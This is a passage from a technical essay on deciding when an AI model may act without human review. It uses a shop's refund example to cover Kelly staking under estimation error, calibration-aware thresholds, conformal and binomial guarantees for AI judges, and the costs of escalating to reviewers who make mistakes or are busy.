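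Chu and colleagues also consider other ways to score a stake, and find that the choice can change the result markedly. Minimising the average squared distance between the stake and the true Kelly fraction gives about 3.9% in the same example, more than 1.5 times the growth-based stake. This method sets the Kelly fraction to zero for every rate below break-even, however far below, so it gives too little weight to the chance that the bet is bad. Another of their measures penalises stakes that are too large more heavily than stakes that are too small. A principal who cares about growth should use the growth-based method, since the growth curve already penalises over-staking more than under-staking.

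### Two different questions

Baker and McHale's argument starts from a model with a fixed true success rate. The shop draws a sample, and the raw success rate varies between samples but on average equals the true rate. The shop then stakes *k* times the Kelly fraction for the raw rate it gets, choosing the *k* that gives the highest growth averaged over all the samples it might have drawn. Under those premises, the best *k* is below 1.

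In Demski's argument, the shop has already seen its sample, and its probability distribution for the true success rate reflects everything it knows. If it averages growth over this distribution, the best stake is the full Kelly stake at the distribution's mean.

SimonM replied to Demski by writing out both averages. With *f*(*q*) for the Kelly fraction at an estimate *q*, Baker and McHale average

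*p* log(1 + *bkf*(*q*)) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *kf*(*q*))

over the possible estimates, while Demski's average has *q* in place of *p* outside the logarithms. In the first expression, the gambler wins at the true rate and stakes according to the estimate. In the second, the gambler wins at the estimated rate too. SimonM agreed that the second expression leads to full Kelly.

SimonM and Demski still disagreed about which expression a gambler should use. SimonM said the gambler in the essay was calibrated but uncertain. Demski answered that a calibrated gambler has no reason to shrink, and that the first expression is written from the viewpoint of someone who knows the true probability, which no real gambler knows.

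Demski seems right about calibrated estimates, because a calibrated estimate is not the same as an unbiased one. An estimate *q* is unbiased if, for a model with any given true rate *p*, the estimates average *p*. It is calibrated if, among all the models that get a given estimate *q*, the true rates average *q*. An estimate with any error cannot be both. If it were, the average of *pq* would equal both the average of *p*² and the average of *q*², so the average of (*p* − *q*)² would be zero.

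The shop's raw 85% is an unbiased estimate. Suppose the shop tested many models whose true success rates varied as its prior assumes, around an average of 75%. Among the models that got exactly 34 of 40 cases right, the true rates would average 83%, which is the posterior mean. This is below 85% because 90% models are rarer than 80% models, so the group would include fewer unlucky 90% models than lucky 80% ones. The shop therefore needs Baker and McHale's factor if it stakes on the raw rate, but not if it stakes on the posterior mean and has a sensible prior.

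Morse was uneasy about Baker and McHale's method for a related reason, since it seemed to him neither properly Bayesian nor properly frequentist. The method is best seen as a fix for people who have a raw rate and no prior. Demski also thought full Kelly seemed too aggressive, but he didn't think this argument showed why.

### Counting the uncertainty once

Shrinking the stake can have the same effect as shrinking the estimate. Morse showed this for a gambler who moves her estimate towards the break-even probability. *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators* (Rising and Wyner, 2012) uses an approximation to log growth to prove it for an investor who estimates the average return on shares from past data. If she puts a fraction *k* of the Kelly amount into shares, she ends up with the same holdings as if she had multiplied the gap between her estimate and the interest rate by *k*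 and then invested the full Kelly amount.

Rising and Wyner then derive the *k* that brings the estimate closest to the true return, measured by average squared error. It is again edge² / (edge² + error variance), although they derive it without considering growth. In their simulation of 1,000 portfolios of 25 stocks each, correcting the estimated returns this way preserved far more growth than knowing the stocks' exact risks and how they moved together. They conclude that fractional Kelly succeeds because it reduces estimation error, not because it reduces risk.

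In the refund example, the raw rate is 10 points above break-even, with a standard error of 5.6 points. The formula gives *k* = 0.0100/(0.0100 + 0.0032), or about 0.76, which reduces the stake from 0.40 to 0.30, close to the 0.32 from the posterior mean. If the shop applied the formula to the posterior mean, it would count the same uncertainty twice. The edge would be 8 points and the standard deviation 5.3, so the extra factor would be about 0.70 and the stake would fall to 0.22.

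| Starting rate | Kelly stake | Extra factor | Final stake | Claims settled before a check | Share of the best growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, 85% | 0.40 | None | 0.40 | 53 | 92% |
| Raw, 85% | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 40 | almost 100% |
| Posterior mean, 83% | 0.32 | None | 0.32 | 42 | 100% |
| Posterior mean, 83% | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 29 | 90% |

If the shop's prior is right, as the last column assumes, counting the uncertainty twice reduces growth by about a tenth, slightly more than ignoring it does. Both mistakes are minor compared with staking 0.80 on the stated 95%. A stake of 0.40 brings wider swings than 0.22, so a cautious shop may prefer 0.22. But it should choose the smaller stake by setting an explicit limit on drawdown, not arrive at it by accidentally counting the uncertainty twice.

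Double-counting is easy when different people handle the two steps. An analyst might report the posterior mean of 83%, and a risk manager might then cut the stake by another 30% because the figure is based on only 40 cases. The analyst should say whether the figure is a raw rate or already includes a prior.

### Why the two answers came out so close

The match between 0.30 and 0.32 depends on the shop's prior. Since the error variance is the raw rate times one minus the raw rate, divided by the number of cases *n*, the formula can also take the form

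*k* = *n* / (*n* + *w*), where *w* = rate × (1 − rate) / edge².

For the shop, *w* is 0.1275/0.01, or about 13 cases, so the shrinkage formula has the same effect as a prior centred on the break-even probability with the weight of 13 checked cases. The shop's actual prior was also centred on 75%, with the weight of 10 cases, so the two stakes were bound to be close.

With other priors, the two stakes can differ widely, and the Bayesian one can be larger. If the previous model had been right 90% of the time and the shop gave that record the weight of 10 cases, the posterior mean would be 86% and the stake 0.44, more than the stake from the raw rate. The Bayesian method doesn't always shrink the stake, because evidence from outside the sample can show that the sample was unlucky.

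Break-even is a better default for a gambler than for the shop, because the odds a bookmaker offers reflect what the bookmaker and other gamblers know. SimonM's second argument for fractional Kelly is that a gambler whose estimate differs from the market's should therefore usually move partway towards the market's, and about halfway if both have equally good information. Demski pointed out that a gambler who does this is staking full Kelly on the revised estimate.

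The shop's break-even probability of 75% comes from the costs of a review and a mistake, so a rise in staff wages would lower it without making the model any less accurate. Shrinking towards 75% is therefore only a cautious habit, and the shop should use evidence about the model as soon as it has some. If it has only the 40 cases, the formula is still a reasonable safeguard. A prior that treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would give a posterior mean of 83.3% and a stake of 0.33, so the shop wouldn't make a large error with either method.

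### Good reasons to stake less

A principal may still have reasons to stake less than the Kelly amount at the posterior mean. One is that it may have selected the cases because their estimates were high. Suppose the shop tries ten prompts, checks 40 cases with each and keeps the prompt with the best record. If the model's true success rate is 83% with every prompt, the best of the ten will still have a raw success rate of about 92% by luck. The Kelly stake for a 92% rate is about 0.66, which would shrink the shop's budget, because at a true rate of 83% the budget grows only at stakes below 0.58.

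The shop's prior of 75%, weighted as 10 cases, would lower the estimate for the winning prompt to 88% and the stake to 0.53, which is still much too high. That prior treats each prompt as a separate model, but prompts for one model probably have similar success rates. A prior that accounted for this would move the winner's estimate most of the way back to the average of the ten prompts. The simplest remedy is to test the winning prompt on new cases and ignore the results used to choose it.

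*The Axiomatic Trader* (Li, 2026) derives a limit on how many strategies a trader can safely compare, given the amount and quality of their data. A trader who has used a share ϰ of this search budget should stake at most 1/(1 + ϰ) of the Kelly amount, which is half Kelly for someone who has used all of it and full Kelly for someone who tested a single idea. The exact limit depends on Li's assumptions about markets, so the shop can't adopt it directly, but the shop would still benefit from counting the prompts, thresholds and models it has tried, since trying more of them is likewise a reason to shrink more.

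If the shop also doubts its prior, or doubts that the checked cases resemble future ones, it can include that doubt in the probability. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that next month's requests will be harder and that the model will be right on only 70% of them. The mean then falls from 83% to 80.4%, and the stake falls to 0.22. The shop would get the same stake by counting its uncertainty twice, but here the cut reflects a specific worry, and the shop can undo it if next month's requests turn out to be ordinary.

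A small amount of such doubt can have a large effect. Grant and Johnstone singled out the worst 2.5% of months in almost a century of monthly returns on American shares. An investor with logarithmic utility who expects bad months to recur at that rate would borrow to hold 221% of her wealth in shares. If she instead expects 6% of future months to be that bad, she would hold only 25%, using the same method to choose her stake.

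Another reason to stake less than the Kelly fraction is that the principal may dislike losses more than the logarithm implies. *The Kelly Criterion* (Whelan, 2026) suggests that people who find Kelly stakes too aggressive are probably more risk averse than that. If the shop's satisfaction with a budget *w* follows −1/*w*, its best stake for a single decision at 83% is 0.17, about half the Kelly fraction. Uncertainty about the 83% doesn't change this stake either, because expected satisfaction from a single decision is linear in the probability, whatever the shop's attitude to risk.

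Uncertainty does matter to such a shop over a long run of decisions, because if the true rate is lower than the shop thinks, it is lower for every decision and the losses accumulate. A shop with logarithmic utility can ignore this, because log growth adds up from one decision to the next. A shop with satisfaction of −1/*w* should cut its stake from 0.17 to roughly half that if it has to fix one stake for 100 decisions and learns nothing along the way. Baker and McHale also studied other attitudes to risk and found that estimation error can call for larger stakes as well as smaller ones.

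Some people are averse to ambiguity and prefer known odds to unknown odds even when the average is the same. A principal with this preference might judge each stake by a pessimistic success rate, as Metel's robust rule does. The shop can be 90% sure that its model's true success rate is above about 76%, which gives a stake of only 0.04. If it insisted on being 95% sure, the rate would be below break-even and the model would get no authority. This preference may be reasonable when a mistake would be hard to defend to customers, but it doesn't correct an error in the arithmetic. The shop would give up almost all its expected growth to protect against the less likely values of the success rate.

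### When the Kelly stake is too small

The Kelly stake can also be too cautious before the shop applies any discount. *Kelly Betting Can Be Too Conservative* (Hsieh, Barmish and Gubner, 2017) considers a bet that nearly always gains the amount staked but very occasionally loses 100 times as much. The Kelly stake on this bet never exceeds 1% of the gambler's money, however unlikely the loss is, because a larger stake could lose more than everything. The paper contrasts this with a gambler who relies on data. If the chance of the loss is one in a thousand, 50 results will contain no losses about 95% of the time, and that gambler would then stake everything.

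The second gambler's boldness seems wrong for a principal if the large loss can really happen, although Hsieh and colleagues consider it closer to common sense. A clean record of 50 cases is very weak evidence against a failure rate of one in a thousand. A shop that relied on such a record would repeat the mistake of staking its whole budget after 40 right decisions out of 40.

Their criticism is stronger where the large loss exists only in the mathematical model. A bell curve allows losses of any size, so if a gambler assumes that returns follow one, the Kelly stake is zero no matter how good the bet is. But when Hsieh and colleagues drew a million results from a bell curve whose average gain was four times its standard deviation, the best stake for those results was about 90% of the gambler's money.

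The shop could run into the same problem by entering an imaginary worst case. If it assumes that any claim might cost 300 units and that all the claims could go wrong together, its budget of 400 units lets the model settle only one claim between checks. This holds whether the assumed chance of such a loss is one in a thousand or one in a million. Capping each refund in ordinary code would rule out the loss, and the shop could then set its stake according to the mistakes the model can actually make.

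## Where to set the threshold when calibration is only roughly known

A shop that doubts its model can risk less on a batch of claims, but either the model or staff must decide each refund request. Doubt about the model's success rate therefore matters only when it changes who decides.

When the model states 95% confidence, the shop estimates from its checks that the model succeeds about 83% of the time, with a 7.5% chance that the true rate is below the break-even rate of 75%. The table shows what the shop would do under each of four rules.

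| Rule | Let the model act if | What the rule assumes | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | The mean is at least the break-even probability | The prior is sensible | 83% against 75%: act |
| Lower bound | The 5% lower bound is at least the break-even probability | Approving a bad model is much worse than holding back a good one | 74% against 75%: escalate |
| Smallest worst-case regret | The estimate is above an adjusted threshold | The error is at most α, in an unknown direction | 83% against 75%, for any α up to 25 points: act |
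| Best worst-case result | The estimate is above the break-even probability | Estimates are right on average on each side of the gate | 83% against 75%: act |

### The average or a safe lower bound

At a success rate of 83%, letting the model decide a request costs the shop 0.68 units on average, 0.32 less than a review. That saving already accounts for the chance that the true rate is lower. The possibility of a rate below 75% reduces the average saving by about 0.01 units, and the possibility of a rate above 75% adds about 0.33. To minimize expected cost, the shop should let the model act.

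The choice of prior matters less here than it did for the Kelly stake. All four priors the shop considered for its 40 cases gave estimates above 75%, so the gate would open with any of them.

The lower-bound rule is stricter. The shop finds the success rate that it is 95% sure the model exceeds, and lets the model act only if that rate is at least 75%. For a bell curve, this bound is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations, or 83% − 1.645 × 5.3 points, which is about 74%. The exact Beta distribution also gives about 74%, so the shop escalates. If the shop required only 90% certainty, the bound would be 76% and the model could act.

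Requiring 95% certainty that a model is good is the right policy if approving a bad model is 19 times as harmful as holding back a good one, however bad or good the model is. But the shop's costs depend on how accurate the model is. A model that is right 74% of the time counts as bad under this rule, yet each request it decides costs only 0.04 units more than a review.

A statistical test applies the same caution in the form of an error guarantee, and it needs no prior. The shop approves its model only if a model at the break-even rate of 75% would score at least as well less than 5% of the time. A break-even model gets 34 or more of 40 cases right 9.6% of the time, so the shop's model, with 34 right, fails. With 35 right, the figure would be 4.3% and the model would pass. Under this rule, a model below break-even has at most a 5% chance of being approved.

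The test also holds back good models. A model that is right 85% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting at least 35 of 40 cases right. When such a model fails, the shop gives up 0.4 units on every request it could have left to the model. A larger sample lowers the share of cases a model must get right to pass, from 87.5% in a sample of 40 to 79% (315 cases) in a sample of 400.

For ordinary refunds, the lower-bound rule seems too cautious. It makes more sense when an approval would be hard to reverse, for instance if the shop plans to dismiss its reviewers, or when the shop must show an insurer that the model meets a standard.

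### Minimising worst-case regret

Sometimes a principal has no usable sample and only a rough idea of how far off the model's confidence could be. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, assume that the principal knows a limit α on the error but not its direction. They look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the extra loss from using a threshold other than the one that would have been best in hindsight. The worst case covers every model and every mix of cases within the limit.

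Their examples come from medicine, where a doctor treats a patient if the predicted risk of disease is high enough. For the shop, letting the model act corresponds to treating the patient, and the model being right corresponds to the patient having the disease. The 1 unit the shop saves when the model is right corresponds to the benefit of treating a sick patient, and the 3 units it loses when the model is wrong correspond to the harm of treating a healthy one.

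Rothblum and Yona derive the best threshold for each of two measures of miscalibration: expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap at any confidence level. In the thresholds below, *c* is the break-even probability.

| Break-even probability | Threshold if the largest gap is at most α | Threshold if the average gap is at most α |
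|---|---|---|
| Below α | 2*c* − α, but at least 0 | 1 + α − α/*c*, but at least the lowest step on the scale |
| From α to 1 − α | *c* | *c* |
| Above 1 − α | 2*c* − (1 − α), but at most 1 | α*c*/(1 − *c*), but at most 1 |

In the middle row, miscalibration doesn't move the threshold, because the worst-case regrets of acting and escalating are equal at the break-even probability. Suppose the shop's break-even probability is 75% and the largest calibration gap is 12 points. With a threshold of 75%, the worst case for acting is that the model states just over 75% and is right 63% of the time, so acting loses 4 × 0.12 = 0.48 units more than a review would. The worst case for escalating is that the model states 75% and is right 87% of the time, so escalating loses 0.48 units more than acting would. Raising the threshold to 80% would lower the first regret to 0.28 units but raise the second to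 0.68.

The balance fails when the costs are so lopsided that the break-even probability is within α of certainty. Suppose a mistake costs 20 units and a review costs 1, so the break-even probability is 95%. A model that states just over 95% could be right only 83% of the time, and letting it act would then cost 2.4 units more than a review. But a needless review wastes at most 1 unit, even if the model is always right. The shop can therefore lower its worst-case regret from 2.4 units to 1 by never letting the model act.

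An average gap calls for more caution than a largest gap of the same size, because the error can be concentrated in some of the cases. With an average gap of 30 points, the model could state 90% confidence on a third of all requests and be wrong on every one of them. The next table applies the formulas to both break-even probabilities.

| α | *c* = 75%, largest gap | *c* = 75%, average gap | *c* = 95%, largest gap | *c* = 95%, average gap |
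|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 75% | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| 6 points | 75% | 75% | 96% | Never act |
| 12 points | 75% | 75% | Never act | Never act |
| 30 points | 80% | 90% | Never act | Never act |

At a break-even of 95%, one extra percentage point of average calibration error is enough to take away all the model's authority. A shop would have to know this error, α, very precisely to use the rule there, and it is hard to estimate.

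Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from two trials with 2,159 brain-injury patients, 23% of whom died within six months. They fitted a standard statistical model to 80% of the patients, and it predicted deaths in the remaining 20% fairly well, with an AUROC of about 0.8. Over 100 random splits, the threshold based on average error did slightly better than the ordinary threshold, while the one based on the largest error often did worse. The largest errors occurred at high predicted risks, where there were few patients, and allowing for them made the rule cautious at low risks too, where the predictions were useful.

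The adjusted threshold improved decisions when the training set was small, but when it was large, assuming a large α did more harm than good. Another test used a model trained without data on which patients had suffered a lack of oxygen, and its predictions for those patients were much less accurate. For some cost ratios, using it to decide their treatment was worse than treating all or none of them. The threshold for an average error of 20 points removed nearly all of that harm.

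These results favour the adjustment when the costs are lopsided and the principal expects an error but can't tell its direction. The shop knows that its model is overconfident, so it should first correct the 95% to 83% and use α only for any remaining error. If that error is about 10 points, the threshold stays at 75% and the model may act. On large refunds, where the break-even is 97.5%, a remaining error of 5 points would be enough to keep the model from acting.

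### When the worst case supports the forecast

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, assume the principal knows that certain averages are right, rather than knowing a limit on the size of the errors. For example, the forecasts might be right on average over all cases, or within each of several bins. Many patterns of true success rates could fit those averages, so they choose the rule that gives the best expected result under the least favourable pattern.

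They write each known average as a condition on the forecast *f* and the outcome *Y*, which is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong:

average of *h*(*f*) × (*Y* − *f*) = 0.

The function *h* picks out the cases over which the forecast must be right on average. If this condition holds for every possible *h*, the forecast is fully calibrated and the principal can treat it as the true success rate. If it holds for none, the forecast carries no information, and the principal must choose the action with the least bad outcome. If it holds for only some, the principal calculates the least favourable success rate at each forecast and acts as if it were true.

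Kiyani and colleagues prove that the principal has no reason for extra caution once the forecast is decision-calibrated. Decision calibration takes only one condition for each available action, so the shop's gate needs two. Among requests with confidence above 75%, the average confidence must equal the share of right decisions, and the same must hold among requests below 75%. The rule with the best worst-case result is then to act on the forecast as given, and further conditions don't change this.

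When only the model's overall accuracy is known, letting it decide just its most confident requests can lose money even if letting it decide all of them would save money. Suppose the model gives 80% confidence on half of the requests and 90% on the other half, and gets 85% right overall. If the shop lets it decide them all, it saves 4 × 0.10 = 0.40 units per request, however the errors are split between the two groups. If the shop lets it decide only the requests at 90%, the shop could lose money on average, because the model could be right on 70% of those and 100% of the ones at 80% and still get 85% right overall.

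Acting on the forecast is best only in this worst-case sense. A shop that knew about the 70% and the 100% would let through only the 100% group and save 0.50 units per request. Decision calibration also doesn't require any discrimination, since even model D passes the test once the shop replaces the model's 95% with 80%.

If the shop knows only that the average within each bin is right, the best worst-case rule treats the whole bin the same way. With a bin from 70% to 80% and an average of 76%, the model would decide requests at 71% as well as those at 79%. The shop can avoid this by putting a bin edge at exactly 75%. Correct bin averages then also make the forecast decision-calibrated.

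Kiyani and colleagues tested their cautious rule on forecasts that were not decision-calibrated. They trained small neural networks to predict daily bicycle rentals and California house prices, and used the predictions to choose among three levels of staffing or investment. This training makes the errors approximately uncorrelated with the forecasts, which gave the cautious rule one condition to use. On ordinary test data, the cautious rule scored lower than acting on the forecast, with 0.463 against 0.474 on bicycles and 0.207 against 0.216 on houses. It scored higher when the outcomes were the worst possible for a decision-maker who trusted the forecast, with 0.412 against 0.393 on bicycles and 0.166 against 0.155 on houses.

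The cautious rule therefore did 2% to 4% worse than its rival under normal conditions and 5% to 7% better under conditions the researchers constructed to hurt the rival. The small loss is worth accepting if such conditions are likely, but we can't tell from the experiment how likely they are.

The simple test is the more useful result for an AI gate, because the shop can compare two pairs of averages much more easily than it can measure calibration at every level of confidence. But the proof assumes that the averages match exactly, and 40 checked cases can't establish that, so the shop still needs some way to allow for sampling error.

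### Guarantees for a threshold chosen from data

The shop could set a threshold on the model's raw confidence instead of correcting the confidence first and fixing the threshold at 75%. It would look for the lowest threshold at which few enough of the accepted decisions are wrong. A threshold chosen this way may have done well on past cases by luck, so the shop can use one of several statistical methods that come with a guarantee for future cases.

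Conformal methods give a guarantee that holds on average. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, use one for language models that judge which of two answers a person would prefer. For a permitted error rate α, their condition amounts to

errors + 1 ≤ α × accepted cases.

The method uses the most permissive threshold that meets this condition on the checked cases. The extra error accounts for the next, unseen case, which could be wrong. If the shop permits a 25% error rate, its sample of 40 passes easily, since 6 + 1 is less than 10, and it would still pass with nine errors.

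The guarantee requires that checked and future cases are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, as when both are random draws from the same stream. The error rate among accepted decisions is then at most α, averaged over the samples the shop might have drawn. Badshah and colleagues set α at 10% and got average error rates between 9.7% and 9.9% over 1,000 random splits of each of their data sets. With an average so close to the limit, many individual samples could produce a threshold whose error rate exceeds it.

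A principal who will calibrate once and then use the result for months may care more about that one sample. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a guarantee for this case, also for language models that act as judges. The principal chooses a permitted error rate α and a chance δ of missing it. The procedure runs as follows:

1. People label a random sample of cases, so that each of the model's judgements counts as right or wrong.
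2. Starting from the strictest confidence threshold, the principal counts the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. From these counts, the principal calculates the highest error rate that remains plausible, using the exact binomial distribution. A rate is plausible if it would produce so few errors at least a share δ of the time.
4. If that upper limit is no more than α, the principal moves to the next lower threshold. At the first failure, the procedure stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

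With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold keeps the error rate among future accepted cases at or below α. Shen's method divides δ among all the thresholds, but stopping at the first failure makes this unnecessary. For the shop's 40 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is 27% with δ = 5%, so the model fails, though it narrowly passes with δ = 10%.

Jung and colleagues compared their procedure with the obvious alternative of taking the lowest threshold that met the target on the labelled sample. They used 500 labelled cases, a δ of 10% and 1,000 random splits of each data set. The "obvious" row in the table uses GPT-4-turbo as the only judge.

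| Task and target | Method | Splits that met the target | Cases the model judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% agreement with people | Obvious | 47.5% | 57.7% |
| Summaries, 90% agreement with people | Tested threshold | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement with people | Obvious | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Chatbot answers, 85% agreement with people | Tested threshold | 91.0% | 63.2% |

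The obvious method missed its target about half the time, as expected of a threshold that only just met the target on the sample. The last column makes the tested threshold look somewhat better than it is, because Jung and colleagues also used a better measure of confidence and several models. Without those advantages, the stricter guarantee would normally leave fewer cases to the model.

### An average error rate is not a break-even rule

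It would be a mistake for the shop to set the permitted error rate at 25% just because its break-even probability is 75%. These methods choose the lowest threshold at which the accepted cases are good enough *on average*, so strong cases can make up for ones below break-even.

Model B shows the effect. It is right on 38 of the 40 requests where it states 95% confidence, and on 42 of the 60 where it states 70%. That makes 20 of its 100 decisions wrong, which is within the permitted 25%, so the conformal rule would let all 100 through at a cost of 80 units. A gate at 75% would let through only the 40 requests at 95% and cost 68 units, with 8 for the two mistakes and 60 for reviewing the other requests.

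To minimise cost, the shop has to check whether the requests just above the threshold are worth automating on their own, rather than judge the accepted group as a whole. It can do this by testing each band of confidence separately. A limit on the average error rate better suits a principal that must meet an external standard, such as a contract that allows mistakes in no more than 5% of answers.

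### How much checking a guarantee takes

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, measured how much work such a standard can require. In their system, one language model answers questions about financial reports and a second scores each answer from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer, up to ten times. Cho and Sun considered 30 possible rules, each combining one of three score thresholds with one of ten limits on the number of attempts. They allowed an error rate of up to 5% and a 10% chance of approving a rule that exceeds it.

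With 1,000 expert checks, the procedure approved a rule in only 3 of 30 repetitions, and the model answered 2.5% of new questions on average. With 5,000 checks, it answered 24%. The error rate was about 1.2% throughout, so the models were already good enough, and the extra checks only provided the evidence for it. Simpler rules that accepted an answer after several high scores in a row either had error rates above 5% or automated at most 1.3% of the questions.

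A rule with a low error rate can still be slow to approve because only some of the checks apply to it. Cho and Sun spread their checks over the three thresholds, and few answers reached the perfect score that the successful rule required. On a harder set of questions, that rule had an observed error rate of 1.48%, but 800 checks were never enough to approve it at a 5% limit. At a 10% limit, they were enough in 22 of 30 repetitions.

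The number of checks needed grows with the inverse square of the margin between the true error rate and the limit. In Cho and Sun's simulations, a margin of 5 points took 600 checks and a margin of 1 point took 16,300. They prove that no procedure can avoid this growth, even one that chooses which answers to check as it goes. A standard approximation gives similar proportions for the shop. A model that is right 83% of the time needs about 165 checked cases for an 80% chance of passing the 5% test against break-even. A model that is right 79% of the time has half the margin and needs about 700.

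Losses that differ in size make matters harder. The binomial calculation counts only right and wrong, so it can't distinguish a mistaken refund of 5 units from one of 50. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, use a more general bound for AI agents, in which each loss can take any value from 0 to 1. The principal may use a threshold if

observed average loss + √(ln(*K*/δ) / (2*n*)) ≤ permitted loss,

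where *K* is the number of thresholds tried and *n* is the number of checked cases above the threshold. The second term is an allowance for luck. With the shop's 40 cases, one threshold and δ = 5%, it is 19 points, so the upper limit on the error rate would be 34%, compared with 27% from the binomial calculation. In a simulation with 40,000 checked records, the allowance was still about 0.010. A policy with a true average loss of 0.0048 could win approval only if the permitted loss was at least 0.015.

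### What a guarantee doesn't cover

All these guarantees describe a group of cases, and none gives the probability that the model is right about the next one. Suppose the model is right on 85% of the requests above the threshold. It could be right on 90% of the requests in English, which make up five-sixths of the total, and on only 60% of the rest. The guarantee for the whole group would hold, but the shop would lose money on average on requests in other languages.

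Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, adds that an average can mislead even about typical use. In Gans's example, a bridge alternates between spans of 2 and 8 metres, and longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walk across is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. A walker who can tolerate 6 metres would wrongly rely on the 5-metre average. The shop would make the same mistake if it tested ten requests of each type and averaged the results when most of its customers send the types that the model handles worst.

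The group of actions the model handles also has to match the group the shop tested. Zhang, Shen and colleagues point out that their bound covers the whole set of accepted actions and may fail for a subset selected afterwards, since that subset could contain most of the heavy losses. If staff take the easy requests above the threshold, the model is left with a harder mix than the one it was tested on. The bound also requires independent records, so Zhang, Shen and colleagues keep only one action from each of the agent's runs.

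Jung and colleagues assume that errors tend to become less common as confidence rises. But in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that with GPT-4 as the judge, agreement with people sometimes fell as estimated confidence rose, for both confidence measures they plotted. They describe this as a weakness in the guarantee. For a fixed list of thresholds, though, the limit on errors still holds, because the procedure can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. The model may, however, get less work than it could safely do, because if the most confident answers are unreliable, or too few to test, the procedure stops at the top of the scale and never reaches a lower threshold that would have been safe.

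The guarantee can stop holding when the cases change. Jung and colleagues tried a mild change, in which the judge compared answers from chatbots that were absent from the labelled sample. The procedure still met its targets more than 90% of the time, and the model judged slightly fewer cases. Shen's thresholds did much worse when moved from science questions to questions about common misconceptions. The theory covers neither change, so a principal who expects new kinds of request has to check some of them.

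Updating the model changes the meaning of its confidence even if the requests stay the same. Reusing staff reviews to recalibrate can go wrong because staff mostly see the requests that the model was unsure about. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) address both problems in *Careful Judge* by giving more weight to past cases that are more relevant to the new case and the current model. Their method keeps the average error within its limit at all times, as long as requests keep coming from the same source and the reviewers are always right. In four tests on text, images, driving and robotics, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human reviews than the methods they compared it with.

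A guarantee also covers only the kind of error that the reviewers looked for. *Toward a Science of Intent* applies the threshold to the probability that an action meets four conditions together: the agent understood the task, used admissible evidence, followed a permitted method and had the authority to act. If each condition held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 81% of the time. If a shop's staff check only whether the customer deserved the refund, they won't learn whether the model relied on last year's returns policy, and they may not find out until the policy affects a decision.

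## What to do with the cases the model may not decide

When the model's confidence about a refund request falls below the threshold, the shop can pass the request to staff, pass it to a stronger model, gather more evidence or leave it undecided. The 75% threshold assumes that staff always decide correctly and immediately, at a cost of 1 unit. If they make mistakes or keep customers waiting, escalation is worth less, and the model should decide more requests alone.

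### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers who get 5% of cases wrong lower the shop's threshold to 70%, because their mistakes add to the cost of escalating. In general,

threshold = reviewer's accuracy − (review cost / error cost).

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same formula for a model that hands its work to a stronger one. The table applies the formula to the shop's ordinary refunds, where a mistake costs 4 units, and to its large ones, where a mistake costs 40.

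| Reviewer's accuracy | Threshold, ordinary refunds | Threshold, large refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75% | 97.5% |
| 95% | 70% | 92.5% |
| 90% | 65% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 55% | 77.5% |

A model that is right 83% of the time should never decide a large refund if the reviewers are always right, but it should decide if they are right only 80% of the time.

Whether escalation helps depends on how accurate reviewers are on the requests they actually receive, which are probably harder than average. Model B, for example, sends staff the sixty requests on which it is right 70% of the time. If the model decided those itself, its mistakes would cost 72 units. Escalating them would cost 60 units if staff were always right, but 84 if staff were right 90% of the time, which is worse than letting the model decide. The shop can estimate its reviewers' accuracy by having a second person recheck a sample of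 escalated decisions.

Some published models of escalation leave out reviewer error. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes perfect reviewers to keep the analysis simple. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) does the same, but suggests that future work consider how a growing backlog might tire reviewers and make them less accurate.

### Reviewers who are busy

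Suppose 100 requests arrive each hour, the gate escalates 30 of them, and each reviewer can handle 10. Three reviewers would be working at full capacity, and because requests arrive irregularly, the backlog would grow without limit. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) states the general condition that requests must reach reviewers more slowly than they can clear them.

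Delays become serious well before that limit. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and one reviewer who handles 10 requests an hour, the average customer waits half an hour for a decision if 8 requests arrive an hour, and an hour if 9 do. Each extra request also delays the customers behind it, so it adds about 2.5 hours of waiting across all customers at 8 requests an hour, and 10 hours at 9.

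If an hour of a customer's time costs the shop 0.1 units, the full cost of a review is 1.25 units at the lower rate and 2 units at the higher one. With perfect reviewers, the confidence threshold for skipping review falls to 69% at the lower rate and 50% at the higher. At 9.5 requests an hour, one more review would cost 5 units, more than it would save even if the model were certain to be wrong. *Queue & AI* (2026) also concludes, from a more general analysis, that the risk of error needed to justify a review rises with congestion.

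The shop therefore can't set its threshold without knowing how busy its staff are. If they can review only a set number of cases each day, they should choose those where a review prevents the largest expected loss, which aren't always the ones where the model is least confident. A perfect review prevents an expected loss of 2 units for a large refund at 95% confidence, but 1.6 units for an ordinary refund at 60%, so staff should review the large refund first.

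### What people add to the model's judgement

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested which cases to give to people. Members of the public, who were paid for accuracy and could search the web, judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. GPT-4o, which had no web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers recalibrated its estimates.

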